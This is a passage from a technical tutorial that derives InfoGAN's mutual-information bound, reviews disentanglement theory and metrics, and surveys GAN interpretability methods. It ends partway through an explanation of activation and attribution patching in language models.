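The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise $V$ and the generator's weights to lower it. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for every real image and 0.2 for every generated one, $V$ is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 = −0.33. If the generated images then improve until the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image, $V$ falls to 2 ln 0.5 = −1.39.

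In practice, the two networks take turns. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated single updates, starting with the discriminator. Early in training, the generated images are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, which leaves the generator with almost no gradient. If $D(G(z))$ is 0.01, the second term of $V$ changes at a rate of only −0.01 with respect to the discriminator's score before the sigmoid. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest training the generator to raise $\ln D(G(z))$ instead, which changes at a rate of 0.99 and has the same end point.

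They also work out the best possible discriminator for a given generator. If $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_G(x)$ are the probabilities of an image among real and generated images, it is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

An image that is three times as common among the real images as among the generated ones gets 0.75. With this discriminator in place, the quantity that the generator has to minimise becomes

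$$-\ln 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_G\big)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero only if they are identical. The ideal generator therefore produces every image exactly as often as it occurs in the data. (This assumes networks with unlimited capacity. Real ones come with no such guarantee.)

The noise $z$ doesn't appear in this formula. The formula depends only on how often the generator produces each image, and many different uses of the noise give the same frequencies. Suppose a generator has two independent noise values, each uniform between −1 and 1, where $z_1$ controls a digit's slant and $z_2$ controls its thickness. A second generator first replaces $z_2$ with $z_1 + z_2$, wrapping around at the ends so that 1.2 becomes −0.8, and then works like the first. The wrapped sum is still uniform and independent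 of $z_1$, so both generators produce every image equally often, and no discriminator could tell them apart. But raising $z_1$ in the second generator changes both slant and thickness, and $V$ has no term that penalises this.

### A code that the generator can ignore

InfoGAN (Chen et al.) splits the generator's input into noise $z$ and a latent code $c$, so an image is now $G(z, c)$. The code is meant to represent the main features of the data, while the noise accounts for the variation that nobody intends to interpret.

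Splitting the input does not by itself give the code meaning, because $V$ does not distinguish the code from the noise. The generator's weights on the code could all be zero, and the images could be just as realistic. Chen and colleagues write this solution as $P_G(x \mid c) = P_G(x)$, meaning that the distribution of images is the same whatever the code is.

A code can also satisfy this equation while affecting every image. Suppose the code and one noise value are each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the generator draws a left-leaning digit if they match and a right-leaning digit if they don't. Flipping the code always changes the image. But someone who sees only the image learns nothing about the code, because a left-leaning digit is equally likely to have come from either code value. A code has a consistent meaning only if it can be recovered from the image without knowing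 the noise.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how recoverable the code is. It builds on entropy, which measures uncertainty:

$$H(c) = -\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c)$$

A code that is always the same has an entropy of 0. One with two equally likely values has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 0.69 nats is one bit.) The conditional entropy $H(c \mid x)$ is the average uncertainty about the code that remains after seeing the image. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

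$$I(c; x) = H(c) - H(c \mid x)$$

Suppose the two-valued code tends to set which way a digit leans, and the image gives no other information about the code. If the lean matches the code 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty about the code is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33 nats, so seeing the image has removed 0.37 nats.

| How often the lean matches the code | $H(c)$ | $H(c \mid x)$ | $I(c; x)$ |
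|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Chen and colleagues would like to subtract $\lambda I(c; G(z, c))$ from $V$, where $\lambda$ is a weight. The generator could then lower its objective by making the images more realistic or by making the code easier to recover from them.

### The lower bound, line by line

Computing $I(c; x)$ requires the posterior $P(c \mid x)$, the probability of each code given an image. This depends on how often each code produces that image over all possible noise. The MNIST generator has 62 noise values, so trying just ten settings for each would take $10^{62}$ forward passes per code.

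InfoGAN avoids this with an auxiliary network $Q$, which takes an image and outputs its own probabilities $Q(c \mid x)$ for the code. These probabilities give a lower bound on the mutual information, a value that the true figure can't be below. The derivation starts from the definition, with the conditional entropy written out as an average:

$$I(c; x) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c \mid x)}\big[\ln P(c' \mid x)\big]$$

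Here $x$ is a generated image and $c'$ is a code drawn from the posterior for that image. Next, split the logarithm using $\ln P = \ln Q + \ln (P/Q)$:

$$I(c; x) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c \mid x)}\big[\ln Q(c' \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c \mid x)}\left[\ln \frac{P(c' \mid x)}{Q(c' \mid x)}\right]$$

For each image, the last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $Q$'s probabilities to the true ones. For any two distributions over the same outcomes, it is

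$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c) \ln \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are equal, and it can't be negative. This follows from the fact that $\ln t \le t - 1$ for every positive number $t$:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c) \ln \frac{Q(c)}{P(c)} \le \sum_c P(c)\left(\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)} - 1\right) = \sum_c Q(c) - \sum_c P(c) = 0$$

The last step holds because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. Dropping a term that is never negative can only make the total smaller or leave it unchanged, so

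$$I(c; x) \ge H(c) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim P(c \mid x)}\big[\ln Q(c' \mid x)\big]$$

In the example where the lean matches the code 90% of the time, suppose $Q$ gives the matching code a probability of only 0.7. The bound is then 0.69 + 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = 0.25. The true mutual information is 0.37, and the gap of 0.12 is the KL divergence. $Q$ does not affect the mutual information, so training it to raise the bound closes this gap. Training the generator to raise the bound can increase the mutual information.

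An overconfident $Q$ gives an even lower bound than a less confident one. If it gives the matching code a probability of 0.9999, the bound is −0.23, although mutual information can never be negative. A low bound may therefore mean only that $Q$ estimates the code's probabilities poorly.

### Drawing the code first

The bound still contains an average over codes drawn from $P(c \mid x)$, the posterior that nobody can compute. The solution is to draw the code before the image. The probability of a particular pair of code and image can be written in either order:

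$$P(x)\,P(c \mid x) = P(c)\,P(x \mid c)$$

On the left side, we draw an image and then a code that could have produced it. On the right side, we draw a code first and then generate an image from it, which is easy.

To see why this works, imagine running the generator a billion times and sorting the runs by the image produced. Among the runs that gave a particular image, each code appears in proportion to its posterior probability. So the code that went into the generator is already a fair draw from the posterior for the image that came out. The bound becomes

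$$L_I(G, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim P(c),\; x \sim G(z, c)}\big[\ln Q(c \mid x)\big] + H(c)$$

Chen and colleagues justify this step with a lemma that draws a second image from the same code. *info gan*, a blog post on the derivation, points out that swapping the order is enough, so the lemma seems unnecessary. It also notes that $x$ here always comes from the generator, never from the training data. $Q$ can therefore learn without labels, because the code used to generate each image is already known. For a code with ten options, raising $\ln Q(c \mid x)$ is the same as training an ordinary ten-class classifier.

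The bound is older than GANs. Barber and Agakov (2003), in *The IM Algorithm*, used it for sending information over noisy channels. In one of their examples, a base station has to recover the bits that several mobile phones send at once. In InfoGAN, the generator is the encoder, the image is the signal, and $Q$ is the decoder. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017), in *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations*, compare this to an autoencoder, which usually compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image. InfoGAN works in the opposite order, turning a code into an image and then the image back into a code.

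Adding the bound to the GAN objective gives

$$\min_{G, Q} \max_D\; V(D, G) - \lambda L_I(G, Q)$$

The code's meaning depends on both terms. With $L_I$ alone, the generator could record the code in the brightness of one corner pixel, and $Q$ could recover it perfectly. Real MNIST digits have black corners, so a discriminator should learn to reject such images. A mark too faint for it to detect might survive, but otherwise the generator has to express the code through differences that also occur between real digits.

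### One training step on MNIST

For MNIST, $D$ and $Q$ share two convolutional layers and a layer of 1,024 neurons. After these, $D$ has only one output, while $Q$ has another layer of 128 neurons followed by outputs that predict the codes. The layers that belong to $Q$ alone add roughly 133,000 weights to about 6.6 million, or 2%, which is why Chen and colleagues describe the added computation as negligible.

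In the code that Chen and colleagues released, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take 128 real digits, without their labels.
2. Draw 128 generator inputs of 74 numbers each: 62 noise values between −1 and 1, the ten-way code (a 1 for the chosen category and nine 0s) and the two continuous codes.
3. Run the generator to get 128 images.
4. Run $D$ on the real and generated images, and $Q$ on the generated ones only.
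5. Adjust the weights of $D$ and $Q$ to tell real images from generated ones more accurately and to give the correct codes a higher probability.
6. Draw 128 new inputs, generate images from them, and adjust the generator's weights to raise both $\ln D$ and the bound $L_I$. The weights of $D$ and $Q$ stay fixed.

The program repeats this 5,000 times.

Suppose one of the inputs has category 3 and a first continuous code of −0.4. If $Q$ gives category 3 a probability of 0.6, this image contributes 2.30 + ln 0.6 = 1.79 to the ten-way code's part of the bound, where 2.30 is the entropy of that code. For a continuous code, $Q$ outputs the centre of a bell curve. If the centre is at −0.1, the guess is off by 0.3. The released code fixes the curve's standard deviation at 1, which reduces the penalty to half the squared error, here 0.045, plus a constant. (The paper describes a standard deviation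 that $Q$ learns.)

In step 6, backpropagation runs from $Q$'s output back to the image's pixels, as it does for a saliency map, and then continues through the generator. InfoGAN uses the gradient to change the generator's weights, so later images from category 3 also become easier to recognise, whatever noise the generator receives. Activation maximisation would instead use the gradient to change only the original image until its category was easier to recognise.

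### Did the code become recoverable?

Chen and colleagues tested this on MNIST using only the ten-way code. Its ten values are equally likely, so its entropy is

$$H(c) = -10 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \ln \tfrac{1}{10} = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$$

The bound can't exceed the mutual information, and the mutual information can't exceed the code's entropy of 2.30, because an image can't remove more uncertainty about the code than there was to begin with. So if the bound reaches 2.30, the mutual information must be 2.30 too, and $Q$ must match the true posterior. The bound would be 0 if $Q$ always gave each category a probability of 0.1, and 2.20 if it always gave the correct category 0.9.

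The bound quickly rose to about 2.30. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN with the same kind of code. They also trained a $Q$ to predict the code from the generated images, but did not reward the generator for making the code predictable. The bound stayed low in this network.

The InfoGAN result is conclusive for that network, because a bound at its maximum leaves no room for error. The ordinary GAN result is a bit weaker, since a low bound could also come from a poor $Q$. Chen and colleagues argue that $Q$ was powerful enough to come close to the true posterior. This is reasonable, because the same kind of network recovered InfoGAN's code almost perfectly. They acknowledge that an ordinary GAN with a different design might make more use of its code, and claim only that nothing guarantees it will.

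Any division of realistic images into ten equally common and distinguishable groups, such as ten levels of stroke thickness, would reach a bound of 2.30, so reaching it doesn't show that the ten categories are the ten digits. In Chen and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the ten-way code did mostly select the digit, and the two continuous codes controlled its slant and width. But the objective can't guarantee this separation. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) point out in *Where and What?* that rotating the axes of the code can mix its features without making it less informative.

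### The weight on the bound

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much realism the generator can lose in exchange for a more recoverable code. Zhao, Song and Ermon derive InfoGAN's objective from the constrained problem of maximising the mutual information while still modelling the data accurately. The weights on the terms then determine how strictly to enforce the constraints.

For discrete codes, Chen and colleagues found that $\lambda = 1$ was enough. The ten-way code can add at most 2.30 to the objective, and $V$ is about −1.39 when the discriminator can't tell real images from generated ones, so the two terms are similar in size.

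A continuous code has no such ceiling. Its entropy is a differential entropy, which uses probability densities instead of probabilities. A density can be greater than 1, so $\ln Q(c \mid x)$ can be positive and can grow without limit as $Q$'s bell curve gets narrower. For a code between −1 and 1, approximate values of the bound are:

| Typical error in recovering the code | Bound, in nats |
|---|---|
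| 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 |
| 0.001 | 6.2 |

Every tenfold gain in precision adds another 2.30, as much as a ten-way code. With $\lambda = 1$, the generator could keep lowering its objective by making more decimal places of the code readable, even if the images got worse. Chen and colleagues therefore typically use a smaller $\lambda$ when there are continuous codes. They used 0.1 and 0.2 for a model with five continuous codes trained on 3D faces.

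The released MNIST code nevertheless uses a weight of 1 for all its codes. The fixed standard deviation probably explains why this works. The average squared value of a code between −1 and 1 is 1/3. If $Q$ always predicts 0, the average loss is half of that, or about 0.17, and perfect prediction reduces it to 0. Each continuous code can therefore improve the objective by at most about 0.17.

Chen and colleagues call $\lambda$ easy to tune, but their settings for images of 3D chairs make me doubt this. They used a weight of 0.05 for the continuous code and 2 for the discrete codes when the continuous code learned to control a chair's width. When it learned to control rotation, they used 10 for the continuous code and 1 for the discrete codes. The weight on the continuous code thus differed by a factor of 200 between two features of the same chairs, with the same learning rates.

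## What do InfoGAN's codes reveal, and about what?

Chen and colleagues judged what their codes controlled by varying them one at a time and looking at the images.

### The 2016 results

On MNIST, InfoGAN's ten-way code mostly determined which digit the generator produced, while changes to the same kind of code in an ordinary GAN had no clear meaning.

$Q$ can also be used to classify real digits, because it gives each category of the ten-way code a probability for any image. The categories have no names, so labels are needed to match each one to a digit, for example category 3 to "7". With this matching, the error rate on MNIST was 5%, compared with 90% for guessing. $Q$ had trained only on generated images and their codes, so this is good evidence that the generator had separated the digits much as people do.

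The two continuous codes controlled the digits' slant and width. Changing either code also changed stroke thickness and other details, which kept the digits looking natural. The codes still worked between −2 and 2, although training had only used values between −1 and 1.

Chen and colleagues reported these features for four other datasets:

| Dataset | Codes | Features they controlled |
|---|---|---|
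| 3D faces | Five continuous | Direction the face points, elevation, lighting, width of the face |
| 3D chairs | One continuous, several 20-way | Rotation or width |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | Four ten-way, several continuous | Lighting, neighbouring digits |
| CelebA (200,000 photographs of celebrities) | Ten ten-way | Direction the face points, glasses, hairstyle, emotion |

(For the chairs and SVHN, the paper's main text and its appendix disagree about the number of codes.)

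The CelebA result is perhaps the most surprising, because one code turned the generated faces from side to side even though no face in the dataset appears in more than one pose. DC-IGN, an earlier method that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, could learn pose and lighting only from images that someone had already grouped by what varied between them.

### The best of five runs

The face and chair pictures are favourable examples. For each feature, Chen and colleagues trained InfoGAN five times and published the run that most resembled the earlier supervised results. If a given feature appears in 30% of runs, the best of five will show it 83% of the time, since $1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83$.

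The InfoGAN paper also used different settings for different features of the faces, as it did for the chairs. Pose, elevation and lighting each had their own learning rates, and pose had a larger weight on the bound than the other two. Only width and lighting came from the same network, so the paper doesn't show that one network learned all four features. The chair network had a single continuous code, so it could represent rotation or width, but not both. When the code represented rotation, the same value could turn different types of chair to different angles.

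The paper shows the effects of two of at least six codes for SVHN, and four of ten for CelebA. Apart from the 5% error on MNIST, people judged the codes' meanings by eye. Someone who sees a row of faces change from stern to happy may call the code "emotion" and overlook a change in lighting. So the 2016 results show that InfoGAN can find recognisable features without labels, but not how often it does.

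### Two codes rotated by 45 degrees

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that a code must match a single feature. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone can't determine which of many possible codes is the disentangled one.

Suppose $c_1$ controls a digit's slant and $c_2$ its width, and both are independent draws from a standard bell curve (a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new codes:

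$$u_1 = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Each new code is also Gaussian, with a variance of $(1 + 1)/2 = 1$. Their covariance is $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. On a graph, the points $(c_1, c_2)$ form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation.

A second generator could convert $u_1$ and $u_2$ back into $c_1$ and $c_2$ and then work exactly like the first. As in the earlier example with two noise values, no discriminator could tell the two generators apart. But raising $u_1$ by 1 would raise both $c_1$ and $c_2$ by 0.71, so the digit's slant and width would change together.

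The theorem extends this to any two or more independent variables that have a probability density. There are always infinitely many invertible ways to mix them that preserve their distribution and make every new variable depend on every old one. InfoGAN's continuous codes are uniform between −1 and 1, so a pair of them fills a square, and rotating the square would move its corners out of range. We can instead convert the codes into Gaussians, rotate those and convert back. This can turn the codes (0.5, 0) into (0.37, −0.37).

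Mutual information can't distinguish the original codes from the remixed ones either. Let $u = f(c)$ be any smooth, invertible remixing, and let $J$ be its matrix of derivatives, so that $|\det J|$ is the factor by which it stretches a small region. Stretching a variable raises its entropy by the average logarithm of that factor, whether or not we have seen the image:

$$H(u) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln |\det J|\big], \qquad H(u \mid x) = H(c \mid x) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln |\det J|\big]$$

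Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the extra term and leaves

$$I(u; x) = I(c; x)$$

The two generators are therefore equal on both parts of the ideal InfoGAN objective, the realism of the images and the information in the codes.

### Can the design of Q favour the right codes?

One reply is that InfoGAN maximises only the lower bound, which depends on the network $Q$. $Q$ is factored, so it predicts each code separately and can't represent correlations between its errors. The bound could therefore favour some codes over their remixed versions.

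To test this, suppose $Q$ estimates slant from an image with a typical error of 0.1 and width with a typical error of 0.4, and the errors are independent. After the 45-degree rotation, each new code mixes both errors, so its typical error is $\sqrt{(0.01 + 0.16)/2} = 0.29$, and the two codes' errors are correlated. If $Q$ learns its own standard deviations, as the 2016 paper describes, a code with typical error $\sigma$ contributes $-\ln \sigma$ plus a constant to the bound. The original codes contribute $-\ln 0.1 - \ln 0.4 = 3.22$ and the rotated ones $-2 \ln 0.29 = 2.47$, leaving out the constants. Training would therefore favour separate codes for slant and width by about 0.75 nats.

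But the preference is for codes whose errors are independent, and these needn't be the ones people recognise. The preference also vanishes if both errors are 0.1. If $Q$'s standard deviation is fixed at 1, as in the released MNIST code, the bound depends only on the squared distance between the true codes and the predicted ones. Rotation doesn't change distances, so for Gaussian codes there is no preference. For uniform codes, the remixing bends the space and can change distances, so some preference may remain.

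Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019), in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, tested InfoGAN without the factored $Q$. They trained it normally for 25 passes through the data, then let $Q$ represent correlated errors. A standard disentanglement score fell to 0.2, the lowest possible with five codes, and training soon broke down. The restriction on $Q$ clearly matters, but the experiment can't separate the restriction's effect on the meaning of the codes from its effect on stability.

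Another reply is that some codes may be easier for networks to learn than others. Zhu and colleagues give some reason to believe this. They took a generator with one code for the colour of a wall and another for the colour of the floor, rotated the two axes by different angles, and used an image classifier to measure how much the image changed along them. The total change was smallest when each axis controlled only one colour. So although the codes are statistically the same in every direction, the way the image changes depends on the direction, and a network could in principle use this difference.

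Locatello and colleagues accept this kind of reply. Their theorem concerns arbitrary generators, and they conclude that success must come from assumptions built into the network and from structure in the data. It is hard to know in advance whether those assumptions suit a new dataset. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, using 50 random starts for each setting. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and the method and its main setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the random start. All six methods were variational autoencoders (VAEs) rather than GANs, so the percentages may not apply to InfoGAN.

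### Measuring disentanglement

Researchers can score codes objectively on synthetic images whose true factors they know. One popular dataset, dSprites, contains simple figures that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position.

The FactorVAE score comes from the paper that introduced a VAE method of the same name. It works as follows:

1. Choose one factor, such as size, and take a batch of images in which that factor is fixed and the others vary.
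2. Use the trained encoder ($Q$, in InfoGAN) to read the codes from the images.
3. Find the code that varies least in the batch, relative to how much it usually varies. That code is the batch's vote.
4. Repeat this for many batches, and assign each code to the factor for which it most often got the vote. The score is the proportion of votes that this assignment gets right.

If one code controls slant and another controls width, the first code stays constant when slant is fixed, and the score is 1. After the 45-degree rotation, both codes vary equally when slant is fixed, so the vote is random and the score is about 0.5, which is chance level for two factors.

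To calculate the mutual information gap (MIG), take the information that the best code carries about a factor, subtract the information that the second-best code carries, and divide by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average of this gap over all the factors. If one code carries 80% of the information about size and the next best carries 10%, the gap for size is 0.7. For the rotated codes the MIG would be 0, because both codes carry the same information about each factor.

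InfoGAN scored poorly in earlier papers. Lin and colleagues raised its FactorVAE score on dSprites from 0.59 to 0.82 by applying newer techniques for stabilising GAN training to the same implementation. Most of the apparent gap between InfoGAN and the best VAE methods was therefore due to poor training.

They then added a term to the objective and called the result InfoGAN-CR, for "contrastive regulariser". It generates two images that share the value of one code and differ in the others. An extra network learns to identify the shared code, and the added term rewards the generator for making this easy. The other codes differ widely within each pair at first, and the differences shrink as training goes on.

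| Method, on dSprites | FactorVAE score | MIG |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| FactorVAE | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| InfoGAN, earlier papers | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| InfoGAN, stabilised | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| InfoGAN-CR, best model selected | 0.92 | 0.45 |

Lin and colleagues took some of the VAE figures from earlier papers. InfoGAN-CR scores highest on the FactorVAE metric, but its average on MIG is below those of FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. β-TCVAE ties for first on MIG but does about as badly as a plain VAE on the FactorVAE metric, so which method disentangles better depends heavily on the metric.

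The theorem still applies with the contrastive term. A powerful enough extra network can recover remixed codes from the two images and identify which one matches, just as it can with separate codes. Any improvement has to come from what is easier for real networks to learn.

The last row of the table uses the selection method ModelCentrality, which trains many models and picks the one whose codes agree best with those of the others. Lin and colleagues reasoned that well-disentangled models should resemble each other, while models that mix factors can do so in many ways. This held on dSprites and on a dataset of 3D teapots, where the selected model had a FactorVAE score of 1.00. The method needs no labels, so it addresses one of Locatello and colleagues' main complaints, that nobody could identify the good runs without labels. It could still fail on a dataset where most models mix the same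 factors in the same way.

Zhu and colleagues point out that InfoGAN-CR had as many codes as dSprites has factors, a number nobody would know for real photographs. Their own method gives the generator two sets of codes that differ in only one code, and penalises $Q$'s errors more heavily for that code than for the others. This encourages each code to produce a simple, easily recognised change. The method scored 0.84 on dSprites, below InfoGAN-CR. On 3DShapes, the synthetic dataset with the walls and floors, it scored 0.92, compared with 0.84 for InfoGAN, 0.89 for FactorVAE and 0.91 for β-VAE. On CelebA, they found that InfoGAN-CR did not separate lighting from smiling.

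Sometimes the same data can be described by different sets of factors, and which set counts as correct is a matter of choice. Zhu and colleagues note that a colour can be described by its amounts of red, green and blue or by its hue, saturation and brightness, and that an unsupervised method has no information about which description someone wants. Similarly, a position can be given by two coordinates or by an angle and a distance. When Lin and colleagues made a version of dSprites based on angle and distance, the leading methods failed to recover those factors.

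### A generator, its images and somebody else's classifier

InfoGAN's codes describe the generator and give some evidence about its training images. A code that adds glasses to faces suggests that some people in the photographs wear glasses. If no code does this, that is very weak evidence that nobody in them wears glasses, since the number of codes is limited and different runs can find different features.

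The choice of training images therefore influences the codes. Bechberger and Kühnberger suggest using this to learn codes for shape, by training on shapes of a single colour so that there is no variation in colour for a code to represent. They didn't test the idea.

InfoGAN's codes do not explain a separately trained classifier, even one that learned from the same photographs. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) describes a network that decides whether a person in a photograph is wearing lipstick. Covering the mouth, or pasting in a different one, hardly changed the network's score, because the network relied on other parts of the face, such as the eyes. An InfoGAN trained on the same photographs might have a code that reddens the lips and nothing else. That code would correctly describe the generator, but anyone who used it to explain the classifier would wrongly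 conclude that the classifier relies on the lips.

To test the classifier, one could vary InfoGAN's lip code, run the classifier on each generated image and see whether its score changes. But this can only test features that the generator has learned to vary.

### Examining a generator that already exists

Two other methods avoid the cost of training a new generator by studying an existing one through its activations.

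In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for units (single channels of a convolutional layer) that correspond to objects. They enlarged a unit's grid of activations to the size of the image, marked where the activation exceeded a threshold, and compared the marked region with the objects found by a segmentation network, which labels each pixel as table, tree and so on. They measured agreement by intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If the unit marks 100 pixels, a table covers 120 and the overlap is 55, the agreement is $55/165 = 0.33$.

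In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables of different colours, materials and shapes, with an agreement of 0.34. It was one of 31 units, out of 512 in its layer, that matched tables or parts of them. Units in the first layer matched almost no objects, those in the middle layers matched objects and their parts, and those in late layers matched materials, edges and colours.

A unit might be active wherever there is a tree without doing anything to produce the tree. Bau and colleagues therefore forced units to zero and saw whether the trees disappeared, then forced the units on and saw whether trees appeared. The average causal effect is the difference:

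$$\delta = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x_{\text{on}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s(x_{\text{off}})\big]$$

Here $s$ is 1 where the segmentation network finds a tree and 0 elsewhere. If it finds trees at 60% of the tested locations with the units on and 10% with them off, the effect is 0.5. Bau and colleagues also adjusted for how common the object is. Most objects depend on several units, so Bau and colleagues searched for sets of units with a large effect. Switching off the tree units in a generator of church images removed trees and left the buildings in place. They also found units that produced visual defects, and switching those off improved the images.

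This is stronger evidence about the inside of a generator than InfoGAN provides, because the researchers directly changed the hidden activations. But the method finds only objects that the segmentation network can recognise.

*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) used principal component analysis, which doesn't require specifying any objects in advance. It finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Applying it to a generator's random inputs would be useless, because they form a round cloud, like the two Gaussian codes, and vary equally in every direction. After a few layers the cloud is no longer round, so Härkönen and colleagues analysed early activations, moved along each direction and looked at how the image changed.

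In StyleGAN2, which generates realistic photographs, the first few directions for faces controlled features such as apparent gender and head rotation. The directions of greatest variation aren't necessarily the most meaningful, though. One changed head rotation and apparent gender together, and Härkönen and colleagues got a purer rotation by applying it only to the first three layers. A person still has to look at what each direction changes and name it.

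The directions also showed patterns that the generators seem to have learned from their training photographs. Making a car sportier put it on an open road, while a family car appeared in woods or city streets, perhaps because advertisements show them in those settings. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. The generator could add wrinkles to adults but hardly any to children. No direction moved a face sideways, because the faces in the training photographs were carefully aligned.

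### Training a generator to explain a classifier

A generator can help explain an X-ray classifier only if it can vary the features the classifier uses. *Explaining in Style* (2021) points out that an ordinary GAN may not learn to generate the signs of a particular disease, and then it can't help explain how a classifier detects them. The paper's method, StylEx, therefore includes the classifier in the generator's training.

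It does this in two ways. The generator receives the classifier's intended output as an extra input, which encourages its internal controls to represent features that affect the classification. The training also compares the classifier's output for a real image $x$ with its output for the generator's reconstruction $x'$, using the KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\big]$$

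Suppose the classifier gives an X-ray a 90% probability of disease and its reconstruction only 60%. The loss is $0.6 \ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 \ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31$. The reconstruction has lost something the classifier relied on, even if it looks perfect to a person, and training adjusts the generator to restore it.

For the lipstick classifier, this loss would push the generator to reproduce the details around the eyes that affect the score. Someone could then vary the generator's controls one at a time and see which ones changed the classifier's answer. InfoGAN's $Q$ only has to recover the codes, so its training does not require the generator to preserve those details.

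## How are these calculations applied to the hidden activations of language models?

Bau and colleagues switched a generator's hidden units on and off to find out which objects they produced. Researchers test the hidden activations of language models in much the same way. But a large model has too many activations to test one at a time, so they often use gradients to estimate the results.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a logit for every token that could come next. Most are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons that processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total at each position,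 called the residual stream. To move information, a head compares a "query" $q$ from the current position with a "key" $k_i$ from each position it can read. A softmax turns the results into attention weights $\lambda_i$, and the head outputs a weighted sum of further lists, the "values" $v_i$:

$$\lambda_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$$

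Here $d$ is the length of the lists.

### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, gives an example for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, a sentence about John and Mary going to a store that breaks off after "John gave the bag to". Save every activation. The right answer is "Mary".
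2. Run it on a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its saved value from the clean run. Let the rest of the model continue from there.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer, using the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

If this difference is 3 for the clean prompt and −3 for the corrupted one, a patch that raises it from −3 to 1.5 closes 75% of the gap. A patch that wiped out all information about the names would bring the difference to 0 and close 50% of the gap, so a result of 50% is less impressive than it sounds.

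Nanda patched the residual stream at every layer and position. In the early layers, the only patch with a large effect was at the second clause's subject, the one word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved directly from that word to the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, caution that the method has many subtleties, including the direction of copying. Network A outputs 1 if either input is 1. With a clean input of (1, 1) and a corrupted input of (0, 0), copying one clean input into the corrupted run raises its output from 0 to 1, but copying one corrupted input into the clean run changes nothing. For network C, which outputs the smaller input, copying one clean input into the corrupted run changes nothing, but copying one corrupted input into the clean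 run lowers the output from 1 to 0. Patching from clean to corrupted therefore finds activations that are sufficient for the answer, while patching from corrupted to clean finds necessary ones.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, since each patch needs its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in one run of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

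### Estimating the patch with a gradient

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $a$ is an activation's value in the run that receives the patch, $a'$ is its value in the other run, and $L$ is the output measure, the estimate is

$$(a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Attribution patching is gradient times input, except that it uses a hidden activation in place of the input and measures the change from another prompt instead of from zero. Nanda calculates that it would be about 30,000 times faster than activation patching when applied to every attention head and position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

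The estimate assumes that the output changes along a straight line. Suppose the output is $\min(h, 1)$ and the activation $h$ goes from 0 to 2:

| | Calculation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Real patch | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| Gradient at $h = 2$ | 0 × 2 | 0 |
| Gradient at $h = 0$ | 1 × 2 | 2 |
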